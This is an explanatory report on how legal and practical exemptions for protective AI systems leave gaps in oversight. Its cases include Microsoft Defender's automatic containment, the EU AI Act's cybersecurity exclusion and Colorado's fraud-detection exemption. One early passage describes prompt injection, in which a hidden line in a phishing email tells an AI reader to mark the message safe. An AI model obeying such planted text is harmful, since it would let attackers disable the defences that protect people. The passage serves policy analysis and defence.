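# Oversight Gaps Created by Exempting Protective and Defensive AI Systems

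## What counts as a protective AI system, and how rules exempt one

A protective AI system is one whose stated purpose is to prevent, detect or stop harm. Examples include antivirus software that uses machine learning, a bank's fraud detector and a missile battery that shoots down incoming rockets. Laws, military directives, company policies and office habits often impose looser requirements on these systems than on comparable ones, usually for reasons that seem sensible. But protective systems also tend to have unusual power over the computers, accounts and people around them, so a mistake or a hijacking can do a lot of damage before anyone intervenes.

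A European company might run two AI systems. The first ranks job applicants. It compares CVs with the job description and gives recruiters the five best matches, which they are free to ignore. The European Commission nonetheless treats such a tool as high-risk under the EU AI Act because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. High-risk status brings the Act's main duties once they take effect. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record-keeping among them. The employer must also tell applicants and workers about the system and have it overseen by people with enough competence, training and authority, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, adds that the employer must inform employee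 representatives before the system goes into use.

The second system watches the company's computers for break-ins. Microsoft Defender, a security product, has a feature called automatic attack disruption, which Microsoft (2026) credits with containing more than 81,000 compromised user accounts a month. AI models combine signals from devices, email and logins. When their output indicates an attack, the software is designed to cut a machine off from the network or suspend a person's account without waiting for anyone's approval. An ordinary company's security software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so none of the duties above apply to it. Yet the hiring tool can only make recommendations, while the security tool can itself restrict the access of anyone who works at the company.

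### The main kinds, and the access they hold

Cyber defence software includes endpoint security agents, which are programs on each computer that watch for attacks and block them, and larger systems that gather signals from a whole organisation. Banks and benefit offices run fraud detectors, which flag payments or claims and may freeze them. AI companies run monitor models, which read the inputs, outputs or actions of other AI systems, or of users, and flag problems. Armed forces have defensive weapons. Safety tests also belong in this category, although a test is an activity rather than a product. A laboratory that runs an AI model on a practice network to learn how dangerous the model is has built a system with a protective purpose, and may give that system unusual freedom.

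An AI system counts as protective if its provider or operator declares that its purpose is protection, whether or not it actually protects anyone. The definition includes older automation that runs on fixed rules.

Some of the newer protective systems are AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or other software, whereas a simple chatbot only answers prompts. Wong and Saade (2025) note in *The Rise of AI Agents* that no single definition of an AI agent is generally accepted. One of their cybersecurity examples is Microsoft's Security Copilot, which sorts phishing alerts on its own and adjusts its detection as human analysts give feedback.

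Agents have a weakness that older security software lacked. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in an email, web page or log file, and the AI that reads it treats it as an instruction. A phishing email, for example, might carry a hidden line telling any AI reader to mark the message as safe. Security agents are especially exposed because much of their work involves reading material that attackers wrote.

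What such an attacker could do next depends on the system's privileged access, which is permission to read, change or shut down parts of a computer system that ordinary programs and users cannot touch. On a Windows computer, the deepest level of access is to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for every other program. Ordinary applications run outside the kernel, in user mode, and the user can restart one if it crashes. Many security products run part of their code inside the kernel.

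Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security tools run in the kernel. Code there can see activity across the whole system. It can load early in startup, in time to catch malicious programs that would otherwise load first. It can block a file or program as it is being created, and it may handle heavy network traffic faster. It is also harder for malware to disable, even when the attacker has administrator rights. But kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", and a fault in it can crash the whole machine, as happened on a very large scale in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

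It is debatable whether protective software needs all of this access. In 2024, Microsoft thought security vendors could do much of their data collection outside the kernel. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) then announced a private preview of a platform on which antivirus and endpoint products run in user mode, as apps do. Microsoft has interests on both sides, since it owns Windows and sells security software. But the move suggests that at least some of the privilege came from how Windows was built and what vendors were used to.

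Privileges can also extend beyond a single machine. To suspend an employee's account, Defender needs authority over the directory that holds the company's logins, and redesigning the kernel would not remove that need.

Speed is another argument for letting protective software act without waiting for a person. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, that began when a user opened a malicious file. After two detectors fired, the software took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and choose a response, and another 26 to cut the device off from the network, with no analyst involved. This is a vendor's account of one success, and Microsoft is also the only source for its claim that the verdicts that trigger isolation have 99 per cent precision. Still, a rule requiring the software to wait for a person would have given the attacker more time. A related feature, predictive shielding,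 goes further. Microsoft says that once an attack has begun, it restricts accounts that the attacker has not yet reached but that the software predicts are likely targets.

### Four forms of exemption

An exemption is any rule, definition or practice that frees a system from scrutiny that comparable systems receive. It can take four forms:

- A law can leave protective systems outside its scope. Colorado's legislature did this for fraud detection when it wrote rules for AI in consequential decisions, meaning decisions about a person's access to such things as work, housing, credit, insurance or public benefits.
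- A law can define its terms so that protective systems fall outside them. The preamble to the EU AI Act, in the passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, declares that components meant solely for cybersecurity are not "safety components" of critical infrastructure.
- An institution can give protective systems a lighter procedure. The Pentagon spares certain defensive weapons the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.
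- People can simply trust protective systems, with no written rule at all. Automatic containment comes with Microsoft Defender for Business, and customers, as Microsoft tells them, need not turn it on, so a small firm can give software the power to cut off its staff without ever having discussed it.

The fourth form is the hardest to find, because there is no text to look up. It may also be the most common.

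Supporters of exempting protective systems argue that delay and disclosure help attackers, so ordinary scrutiny could leave people less safe. Opponents argue that a system's good purpose does not limit the damage it can do.

### When an exemption leaves a gap

An exemption leaves a gap in oversight only where no other rule requires the missing scrutiny. In the EU, security software that one clause exempts is still regulated under other rules.

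A second European Union law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of hardware and software products. It lists anti-malware software, firewalls, intrusion detection systems and the central systems that collect security alerts as "important" products, which face special procedures for proving that they comply. A category can be listed if the security of other products depends on it, or if it could disrupt, control or damage a large number of them. The second ground is very close to the worry about privileged access, and under the Act, a product gets more scrutiny because it is security software.

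The Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, however, mostly concern the security of the product itself, such as having no known exploitable weaknesses at release, protection against unauthorised access, and prompt security updates. Products must also minimise their own negative impact on the availability of services that other devices provide, and a regulator might stretch that requirement to cover a tool that keeps disconnecting healthy machines. But the requirements set no limit on false positives, the harmless people, files or aircraft that a protective system flags as threats. They also do not require a person to oversee the software's decisions, or anyone to tell an employee why an account has stopped working. EU law therefore leaves a partial gap for the security tool in the opening example, because it covers the tool's resistance to attack much more fully than the accuracy of its decisions.

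Vendors voluntarily cover some of the remainder. Microsoft reports that it holds containment actions to a confidence level of 99 per cent or higher, tests new detectors in an audit mode, and then releases them gradually. The customer's security team can undo every automatic action. These precautions are sensible, and better than many organisations would design for themselves, but Microsoft does the measuring. If one containment in a hundred were wrong, 81,000 a month would include about 800 people who had lost access by mistake. Most would presumably get it back quickly, but neither law requires anyone to count them.

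Oversight gaps can also arise without an exemption, when nobody has written rules for a whole class of systems, protective or otherwise. These gaps need a different remedy because there is no clause to repeal.

### Purpose or consequence

Many exemptions depend on how a law classifies AI systems. It can classify a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states for it, or by what happens when the system fails.

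Under the AI Act, a part is a "safety component" if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives examples of each. A camera system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near qualifies because of its purpose. Software that times the closing of lift doors qualifies because of what happens if it fails. The provider may only want the lift to run efficiently, but doors that close at the wrong moment can injure people. Software that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component because it meets neither test.

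EU legislators kept the two tests when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bases the safety function on the purpose the provider declares, and it excludes systems that serve only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety. It still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider intended.

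A test based on a system's purpose is easier to apply than one based on its consequences, because the provider can state the purpose in writing for a regulator to read before the product goes on sale. But the provider also chooses the wording. A test based on consequences is closer to what people care about, but its result depends on where the customer installs the system. A security agent that isolates an office laptop by mistake is a nuisance, but the same mistake is dangerous if the computer is in an operating theatre.

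A protective purpose brings the robot's camera under the AI Act's rules, because the harm in question is physical injury. But it takes software meant solely for cybersecurity out of the "safety component" category, even though a failure of that software might stop the same factory. A consequence test in the EU's form would also miss some important harms, such as an employee being unable to log in for a day, because it covers only danger to health, safety and property.

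### Three ways of doing harm

A protective system can do harm because it errs, because someone takes it over, or because its own operator misuses it.

Errors include false positives, missed attacks and software faults. In a takeover, an attacker gains control through a stolen password, a flaw in the code or a prompt injection, and gets whatever access the system had. Misuse can happen even when the system works correctly and nobody has broken in. For example, a manager might search a security tool's records to find out which employee spoke to a journalist. The manager is using the tool much as its makers built it, but for a purpose they did not declare.

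These categories can overlap. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes an attack in which the intruder never gains control of the defence. The attacker produces activity suspicious enough to cross the software's high-confidence threshold, and the defence then shuts the organisation out of its own systems. This is probably best classed as an error, since the software has misjudged the situation, but the attacker picks its time and target. Figures like Microsoft's 99 per cent measure precision in everyday operation, which is weak evidence of how software will behave against someone who is trying to set it off.

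Four questions apply to each case: what the rule or practice exempted, why, what went wrong or could go wrong, and whether the exemption contributed. The last is the hardest to answer, because harm can follow an exemption without being caused by it. The test is whether the scrutiny the system escaped would have caught the fault. Sometimes it would not have. A reviewer who reads a security agent's documentation once a year has little chance of stopping a bad update that reaches every machine in an hour.

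## The EU AI Act's exclusion of cybersecurity systems

The EU AI Act keeps cybersecurity software out of its high-risk rules for critical infrastructure by means of one sentence in its preamble. The preamble to an EU law is a series of numbered recitals, which explain the articles but do not bind anyone by themselves. The articles contain a test that may bring some of the same software back in, and legislators restated that test in July 2026. It is therefore unclear whether the Act's main duties will apply to an AI system that can disconnect the computers running a waterworks. (Separate clauses spare financial fraud detectors and military or national security systems.)

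### How a system in critical infrastructure becomes high-risk

Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk in two situations. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or medical device, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Article 6(2) applies to uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of the annex covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

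Take a company that sells software for spotting dangerous pressure in water mains. The company classifies its own product, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the result. Following the Act and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it would work through four steps:

1. The software has to be an AI system, which means that it infers from its inputs how to generate its outputs. An alarm that sounds whenever pressure passes a fixed number probably does not count.
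2. The customer has to be a critical entity. In the European Commission's reading, this means that a member state has formally identified the operator as critical under a 2022 directive on essential services. A waterworks that no government has named is outside the category, whatever would happen if its software failed.
3. The software has to be a safety component under one of the two tests in Article 3(14), the purpose test (a safety function) or the consequence test (danger if it fails).
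4. No opt-out may apply. Article 6(3) releases systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they only perform a narrow procedural task. A provider that uses this opt-out must still document its reasoning and register the system.

The second step is awkward for vendors because they may not know which of their customers a government has named. The Commission answers that a vendor can build to the high-risk standard anyway, and that a utility can require compliance in its contracts without explaining why.

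Water-pressure software would be high-risk under the AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on the Commission's help site, lists a pressure sensor for water systems among its examples. Adding a human check would not change the classification, because the Commission holds that human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose. The Act therefore does not classify systems by whether they can act alone, although that ability is much of what makes protective systems dangerous.

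High-risk systems face requirements beyond the paperwork that applied to the hiring tool. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. Under Article 15, the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and make it resilient to errors and to manipulation by outsiders. The provider must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents, within two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The operator must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

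These duties are somewhat lighter for infrastructure than for other high-risk uses. Providers can certify their own compliance, registration is national instead of in the EU database, and operators need not carry out the fundamental rights assessment that the Act requires of many public services. Even so, a vendor avoids a lot of work if its product falls outside the category.

### The exclusions in Recitals 54 and 55

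*Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of critical infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Under the recital, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components.

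The recital gives no reason for the exclusion. One plausible reason is that the Act borrowed the idea of a safety component from product safety law, where it usually means a device such as a guard or an alarm that prevents bodily injury, whereas a firewall primarily protects data. Legislators were also writing separate cybersecurity laws at the time. And a vendor could fairly argue that its detectors have to change as fast as attackers do, which is hard to do under rules centered on documentation and assessment before sale.

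Recital 54 contains a parallel exclusion for biometric systems meant solely to enable cybersecurity and personal data protection measures. Biometric systems recognise people by their bodies or behaviour, and Annex III classifies several uses of them as high-risk, including identifying people at a distance and inferring their emotions. The exclusion might cover software that compares the typing rhythm on a company account with the rhythms of known staff to detect an intruder. Annex III has a narrower exception for systems that only verify that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. The wider cybersecurity exclusion appears only in the preamble.

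The exclusion's placement in a recital matters because EU courts give recitals limited legal effect. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it held that a preamble also cannot justify interpreting those provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording. A recital can therefore settle the meaning of an ambiguous article, but the cybersecurity exclusion applies only where the wording of the articles allows it.

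A provider that relies on Recital 55 also does not have to keep an assessment on file for the authorities, because its product never enters the category. The Article 6(3) opt-out does require providers to keep one.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on high-risk classification. It published a draft on 19 May, "after various delays", according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Businesses could comment until 23 July, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. In early December there was no sign that it had adopted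 one.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they will probably determine the outcome of most cases. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from them, so that a provider who disagrees will need documented reasons to defend its choice.

Paragraphs 180 to 187 of the draft deal with safety components in critical infrastructure. The European Commission starts from the protective function of the AI system and asks whether it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks that would injure people or damage property. Systems that merely inform, organise or optimise are outside. So is a system that passively conveys data. The Commission then lists six functions, and a system is a safety component "only if" it performs at least one of them:

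- detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm
- detecting a need for maintenance, if neglecting it may lead directly to such harm
- preventing harm, for example by stopping operations from starting when something looks abnormal
- controlling or limiting harm
- mitigating its consequences, for example through a safe stop
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

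Components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm are also excluded, as are those designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. Providers should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

In paragraph 187, the Commission maintains that a system used solely for cybersecurity has no direct safety role, so it cannot be a safety component and cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2). It gives four examples: a system that helps detect unauthorised access, one that finds suspicious email addresses and stolen data, one that engages attackers to learn their methods, and an AI honeypot.

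A honeypot is a decoy computer set up to look like a valuable target so that intruders waste time on it and reveal themselves. Many honeypots only watch and record, but the one in the Commission's example is meant to identify and neutralise threats in real time. The draft does not specify what neutralising may involve. It could mean dropping a connection to the decoy, which harms nobody, or shutting off a real machine from which the attack seems to come. The exclusion covers both, although the difference between them would be large at a power station.

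The exclusion is odd when compared with some of the other examples. A real-time translation tool for transport staff is high-risk because drivers and control centres need to understand each other. The AI Act Service Desk also counts cameras, radar and drone controls that guard the perimeter of an electricity site as high-risk, but not AI that monitors the grid's communication networks for intruders, although the perimeter systems are presumably also there to keep out third parties.

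The phrase "only if" is a more serious difficulty. Article 3(14) contains a purpose test and a consequence test, joined by "or", but the Commission's six functions all belong to the purpose test. For regulated products, by contrast, the Commission applies both tests. Besides the lift doors, it cites lane assistance in a car, which may be intended for the driver's comfort but can steer the car into a collision, and a crop sprayer that does not account for people nearby.

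The draft is inconsistent even about infrastructure. The chapter's general rule leaves consequences out, but the European Commission relies on them in one of its road examples, a traffic control system that gives some road users priority over others. It justifies calling the system high-risk partly by what would happen if it malfunctioned, including gridlock and blocked ambulances.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

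Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, rewrote the definition in Article 3(14) that the draft guidelines interpret. The EU explained that the old definition was unclear and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. Under the new definition's purpose test, the intended purpose must be to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property.

Three new paragraphs in Article 6 refine the definition. Article 6(1a) lists the harmless purposes, such as convenience and service efficiency. It applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", so it covers infrastructure as well as products. Under Article 6(1b), AI systems whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components" despite this list. A system whose failure would damage only property does not qualify under Article 6(1b), but it still does under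 the definition.

Article 6(1c) concerns only products. A product that needs an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meets the condition in Article 6(1). A connected device whose outside assessment deals only with cybersecurity would presumably no longer meet it either.

When legislators revisited the definition, they wrote a list of exclusions into the articles, but none of the new provisions mentions cybersecurity. They left the cybersecurity exclusion in Recital 55.

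The amendment also postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

A grace period extends the delay for older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A security agent launched in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, even if a court later found that such agents are high-risk. How long would depend largely on whether replacing the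 underlying AI model counts as a significant change, which the amendment does not specify.

### An AI agent at a water utility

Suppose a company supplies water to a city of 300,000 people, and its government has identified it as a critical entity. Operators monitor flows and set targets from supervisory computers, and small controllers beside the pumps carry out those targets. The company buys an AI agent to guard this network. The agent reads logs and network traffic, and when it classifies a computer as compromised, it disconnects that computer without human approval. The vendor's manual lists cybersecurity as the agent's only purpose.

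One night an engineer installs a legitimate update from an unfamiliar laptop, and the agent mistakes this for an attack. It isolates the supervisory server and the computer that passes flow readings to the chlorine controller. The controller keeps dosing according to the last reading it received, although the flow has since halved. The operators' screens go blank, so someone has to drive to the site. In a better-designed plant, the controller would measure the flow itself, and the same mistake would be only an inconvenience.

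One argument for leaving this agent outside the high-risk category is that its only purpose is cybersecurity, which Recital 55 excludes. The draft guidelines also exclude systems intended to prevent damage by third parties, as this agent is. Its ability to act alone does not matter, as the honeypot shows. The guidelines further require a direct link to harm. The AI Act Service Desk leaves out a forecasting tool whose errors could upset the balance of the electricity grid, because the link is indirect. The link is also indirect in the chlorine accident, which requires a poorly designed controller as well as a mistake by the agent.

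Supporters of this reading can also answer the argument from Article 6(1b). That paragraph begins by referring back to Article 6(1a), so it may be meant only to stop providers from hiding dangerous systems behind labels such as "convenience". The consequence test was also already in the Act in 2024, when the same legislators wrote Recital 55, and they evidently saw no conflict between the two.

Recital 55 would still serve a purpose if the consequence test applied to security tools. Without the recital, a vendor might worry that any software protecting a waterworks from sabotage has a safety function, and so is high-risk because of its purpose. The recital removes that worry, but this does not show that the legislators also meant to exempt security tools that can themselves endanger people when they malfunction.

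The wording of the articles favours including the agent. Article 6(1b) is unconditional, and a recital cannot override it. The draft guidelines came out seven weeks before legislators adopted the amendment, so the final version may not keep their "only if" condition. The Commission's reasons for its examples also support including the agent. The Commission excludes the grid's cybersecurity monitor partly because it only alerts staff and runs independently of the equipment that controls the grid. It excludes a tool that warns of power cuts because the tool does not act by itself and a wrong warning causes no outage. The water agent, by contrast, acts by itself on the control computers, and a wrong decision can cut the operators off from their plant.

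The wording of Annex III is another obstacle, because it covers systems "intended to be used as safety components" and this vendor does not intend its system to be one. But Article 6(1) uses nearly the same words for products, and the Commission accepts that the lift software can qualify under it regardless of what its maker intended. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, makes the same point from the Commission's guidance, noting that the consequence test covers systems that seem at first to have nothing to do with safety. It would be strange for the same phrase to mean something different in the next paragraph of Article 6.

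Distinguishing two ways the agent can fail can partly reconcile the two readings. The agent may miss an attack, in which case the attacker causes the damage. If that were enough for high-risk status, almost every firewall at a waterworks would qualify, and Recital 55 sensibly prevents this. The agent may also disconnect a healthy machine and so cause the damage itself, and the consequence test applies naturally to that failure. No text draws this distinction, but it gives both the recital and Article 6(1b) a purpose.

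Under the Act's wording alone, the agent is probably high-risk at plants where losing the network endangers people. But it will almost certainly be sold as an ordinary product, because the vendor classifies it, the draft guidelines support the vendor's classification, and the danger depends on a controller the vendor may never see. The high-risk reading would have no effect until someone challenged the classification in court.

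The result could change if the vendor's brochure also advertised the agent as a way to spot tampering with chlorine readings, because its purpose would no longer be solely cybersecurity. The European Commission looks at sales material as well as manuals, and it will not accept a disclaimer in the terms of service if the rest of the presentation promotes a high-risk use. A vendor also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting the agent into modules, since linked components that jointly serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. Still, a vendor that wants to avoid that classification has an incentive to describe the product narrowly, which does not reduce the agent's access.

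The utility might also change the agent's job, for instance by letting it close valves during a suspected attack to keep contaminated water from reaching homes. This would give the agent a safety function, and by changing the intended purpose, the utility would legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original vendor must then supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor that puts this exclusion in the contract could leave the utility with duties it lacks the information to fulfil.

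### Whether other law fills the gap

Defenders of the exclusion can reply that security software already has its own rules. The Cyber Resilience Act governs its manufacturers, and the NIS2 Directive governs providers of important services, including water companies.

The Cyber Resilience Act divides "important" products into two classes. Class I includes anti-malware software and systems that collect security alerts, and makers can assess these products themselves if they follow recognised standards or certification schemes. Class II includes firewalls and intrusion prevention systems, which generally need an outside assessment. Classification depends on a product's core function, so the water agent would probably be in Class II. The law is stricter here than the AI Act, which would let the same vendor certify itself. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the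 AI Act's duties for infrastructure, but makers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover a security service that runs entirely in the cloud, although NIS2 covers many providers of such services.

NIS2 applies to medium-sized and large water suppliers, and to any supplier a member state has identified as critical. They must manage the risks to their networks, plan for continuity and check the security of their own suppliers. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable if the company breaks the rules. The company must send the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. An incident doesn't have to involve an attacker, so a mistaken isolation that interrupted the water supply would qualify. As a directive, NIS2 works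 through national laws, and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

Only one AI Act duty can be met by complying with these laws instead. Under the new Article 42(3), which the European Union added to make an existing rule more visible, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The system must still meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements. The provision doesn't apply to tools that Recital 55 excludes from the high-risk category, so how far those tools face similar requirements depends on what the other laws happen to cover.

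| AI Act duty | Nearest duty in the cybersecurity laws | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Security requirements under the Cyber Resilience Act | Little, though the AI Act is more explicit about attacks on AI models |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | None specific to AI decisions | Any duty to measure and disclose how often the agent is wrong |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Managers approve security measures under NIS2 | A design that lets staff understand, override and stop the agent |
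| Risk management (Article 9) | Cyber risk assessments by maker and operator | A full assessment of harm from the agent's own mistakes |
| Data governance (Article 10) | None | Checks on the data used to train and test the agent |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Records of security-relevant activity | A duty to keep records of the agent's decisions for six months |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Reports by the operator under NIS2, and by the maker for security faults | A report from the maker when the agent errs without any security fault |

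As with the office security tool described earlier, these laws therefore deal with hijacking much better than with error.

The 2026 amendment shows how legislators can avoid such gaps. They moved machinery from the AI Act's direct duties to the EU's separate law on machines, but ordered the Commission to add equivalent requirements to that law by August 2028. These must cover the AI Act's technical requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Another new provision lets the Commission reduce overlapping duties for other products only if the alternative rules protect people equally well. Recital 55 has no such condition, so nobody has to show that the cybersecurity laws protect people as well as the duties they replace.

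The exclusion cannot have contributed to any accident yet, because the high-risk duties do not apply to anyone until December 2027. Those duties probably would not have prevented the accident at the hypothetical waterworks. A stop button is little use when the decision takes seconds in the middle of the night, and a vendor's risk assessment would probably not have covered one particular customer's chlorine controller. The utility's engineers are more likely to know what each machine does when it loses its signal, and NIS2 gives them a reason to find out. But they would still have to decide how much power to give the agent without having a right to know its error rate.

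## Colorado's exemption for fraud detection, tested on Michigan's false accusations

In 2024, Colorado's legislators exempted anti-fraud software only where it had no real influence on decisions about matters such as people's jobs, loans and benefits. In 2026, before that law took effect, they replaced it and dropped the condition. From January 2027, someone who loses a benefit in Colorado because software flagged possible fraud will probably have fewer rights than someone who loses it for another reason. Michigan's experience shows what can go wrong without such rights. Between 2013 and 2015, its unemployment agency let a computer system issue fraud accusations against tens of thousands of people, and the state later withdrew a great many of them.

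### The 2024 exemption and its condition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped someone decide and could have changed the outcome. A fraud score that a caseworker read before refusing a claim would have qualified.

Colorado's original bill did not exempt fraud detection. It exempted antivirus software, firewalls, calculators and other routine tools, provided they did not carry out decisions or substantially help people make them. Senator Rodriguez, the sponsor, then rewrote the bill on the Senate floor. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* added cybersecurity to the exemptions, along with anti-fraud technology "that does not use facial recognition technology". Both lost the exemption if they "make, or are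 a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". The governor approved the act with the same wording on 17 May 2024.

Colorado's exemption for anti-fraud tools excluded almost nothing that the law would otherwise have covered. A system was high-risk only if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and an anti-fraud tool was exempt only if it did neither. Any tool that qualified for the exemption was therefore already outside the law's scope. The list of exempt technologies probably served to reassure vendors, since a firewall maker, for example, would prefer to see firewalls named than to have to interpret a definition.

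Under a second, more substantial clause, nothing in the act restricted anyone's ability to prevent, detect or respond to fraud and security incidents, though this clause also excluded facial recognition. A bank might have relied on it to withhold an explanation that revealed how it detected fraud. But anyone claiming such an exemption had to prove that it applied, and it is hard to see how letting a customer correct a wrong address would have stopped the bank from detecting fraud.

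### What changed in 2026

The 2024 act never applied to anyone. Legislators postponed it to June 2026. On 27 April 2026, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce it, or any law amending it, until the state had finished writing rules and the court had ruled in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, 2026). The replacement became law on 14 May (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026) and covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected that start date (*A view from DC*, 2026).

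The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* dropped the condition. The bill gives people rights when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision, but it lists activities that don't count as consequential decisions. One item covers "activities relating to technologies used for cybersecurity", along with spam filtering, system reliability and controls against money laundering. Another covers "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". Both exclusions apply regardless of how much the technology affects the outcome. The bill also excludes antivirus software, anti-malware and firewalls from its definition of automated decision-making technology.

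The omission looks deliberate, because several neighbouring items do carry a condition. Routine academic administration, for instance, is exempt only if it does not materially influence a decision. The drafters also dropped the facial recognition limit from the fraud item but kept a version of it for sanctions checks. Since the fraud item expressly includes identity verification, a benefits office that cuts off a claimant because a face-matching tool failed may be exempt. The act contains no explanation for these changes.

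Consumer advocates could still argue for a narrower reading of the exclusion, in which running a fraud check is an exempt "activity" but stopping someone's benefits afterwards is a separate decision that the act still covers. They could also point to a later provision that lets companies withhold information if releasing it would compromise a fraud prevention programme. There would be much less need for that provision if fraud decisions were wholly outside the act. The fraud item also ends with the words "required under state or federal law", which might limit the exclusion to checks that the law demands.

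These arguments are reasonable, but the broader reading seems more likely to prevail. Running a check is not a decision about anybody, so an exclusion limited to running checks would exclude very little. Under the broader reading, the withholding provision would still have a use in ordinary lending decisions, where a full explanation might incidentally reveal a fraud control. The closing words are part of a list of examples introduced by "including", and examples do not normally narrow the general term before them. The attorney general can clarify the act by rule, and could settle the matter without new legislation.

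On the broader reading, a person whose case falls under the fraud exclusion loses the following:

- **Notice.** The company or agency need not tell people that it uses automated technology in such decisions.
- **Explanation.** Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, others receive a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's part in it. On request, they can also learn the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.
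- **Correction.** Others can have factually wrong personal data put right, though not opinions, predictions or scores.
- **Human review.** Others can ask a trained person with authority to overrule the system to reconsider the case, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The exemption also removes some duties that people never see. The developer of a purely anti-fraud product need not tell its customers about the product's known limitations, and those customers need not keep records of the product's decisions for three years.

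Whether someone has these rights can depend on how the software labels its finding. Suppose a letting agency in Denver uses software to screen applicants for a flat. If the agency refuses an applicant because the software scores her as likely to pay late, she has all of these rights. If it refuses her because the software marks her payslip as a probable forgery, she may have none of them, although she has lost the same flat and the mistake is simpler to correct. Vendors therefore have the same incentive to choose their labels carefully as they do under the EU's cybersecurity exclusion. The cybersecurity exclusion has the same effect on an employee whose company dismisses him after a security tool identifies him as an insider threat.

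Even people the act covers may wait some time for enforcement, because only the attorney general can enforce it and they cannot sue under it themselves. The cover letter to the draft rules of 6 October contains a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least a year's delay. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

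### Michigan's false accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. The software applied rules that people had written and did not learn from data, so it was not AI as most recent laws define the term.

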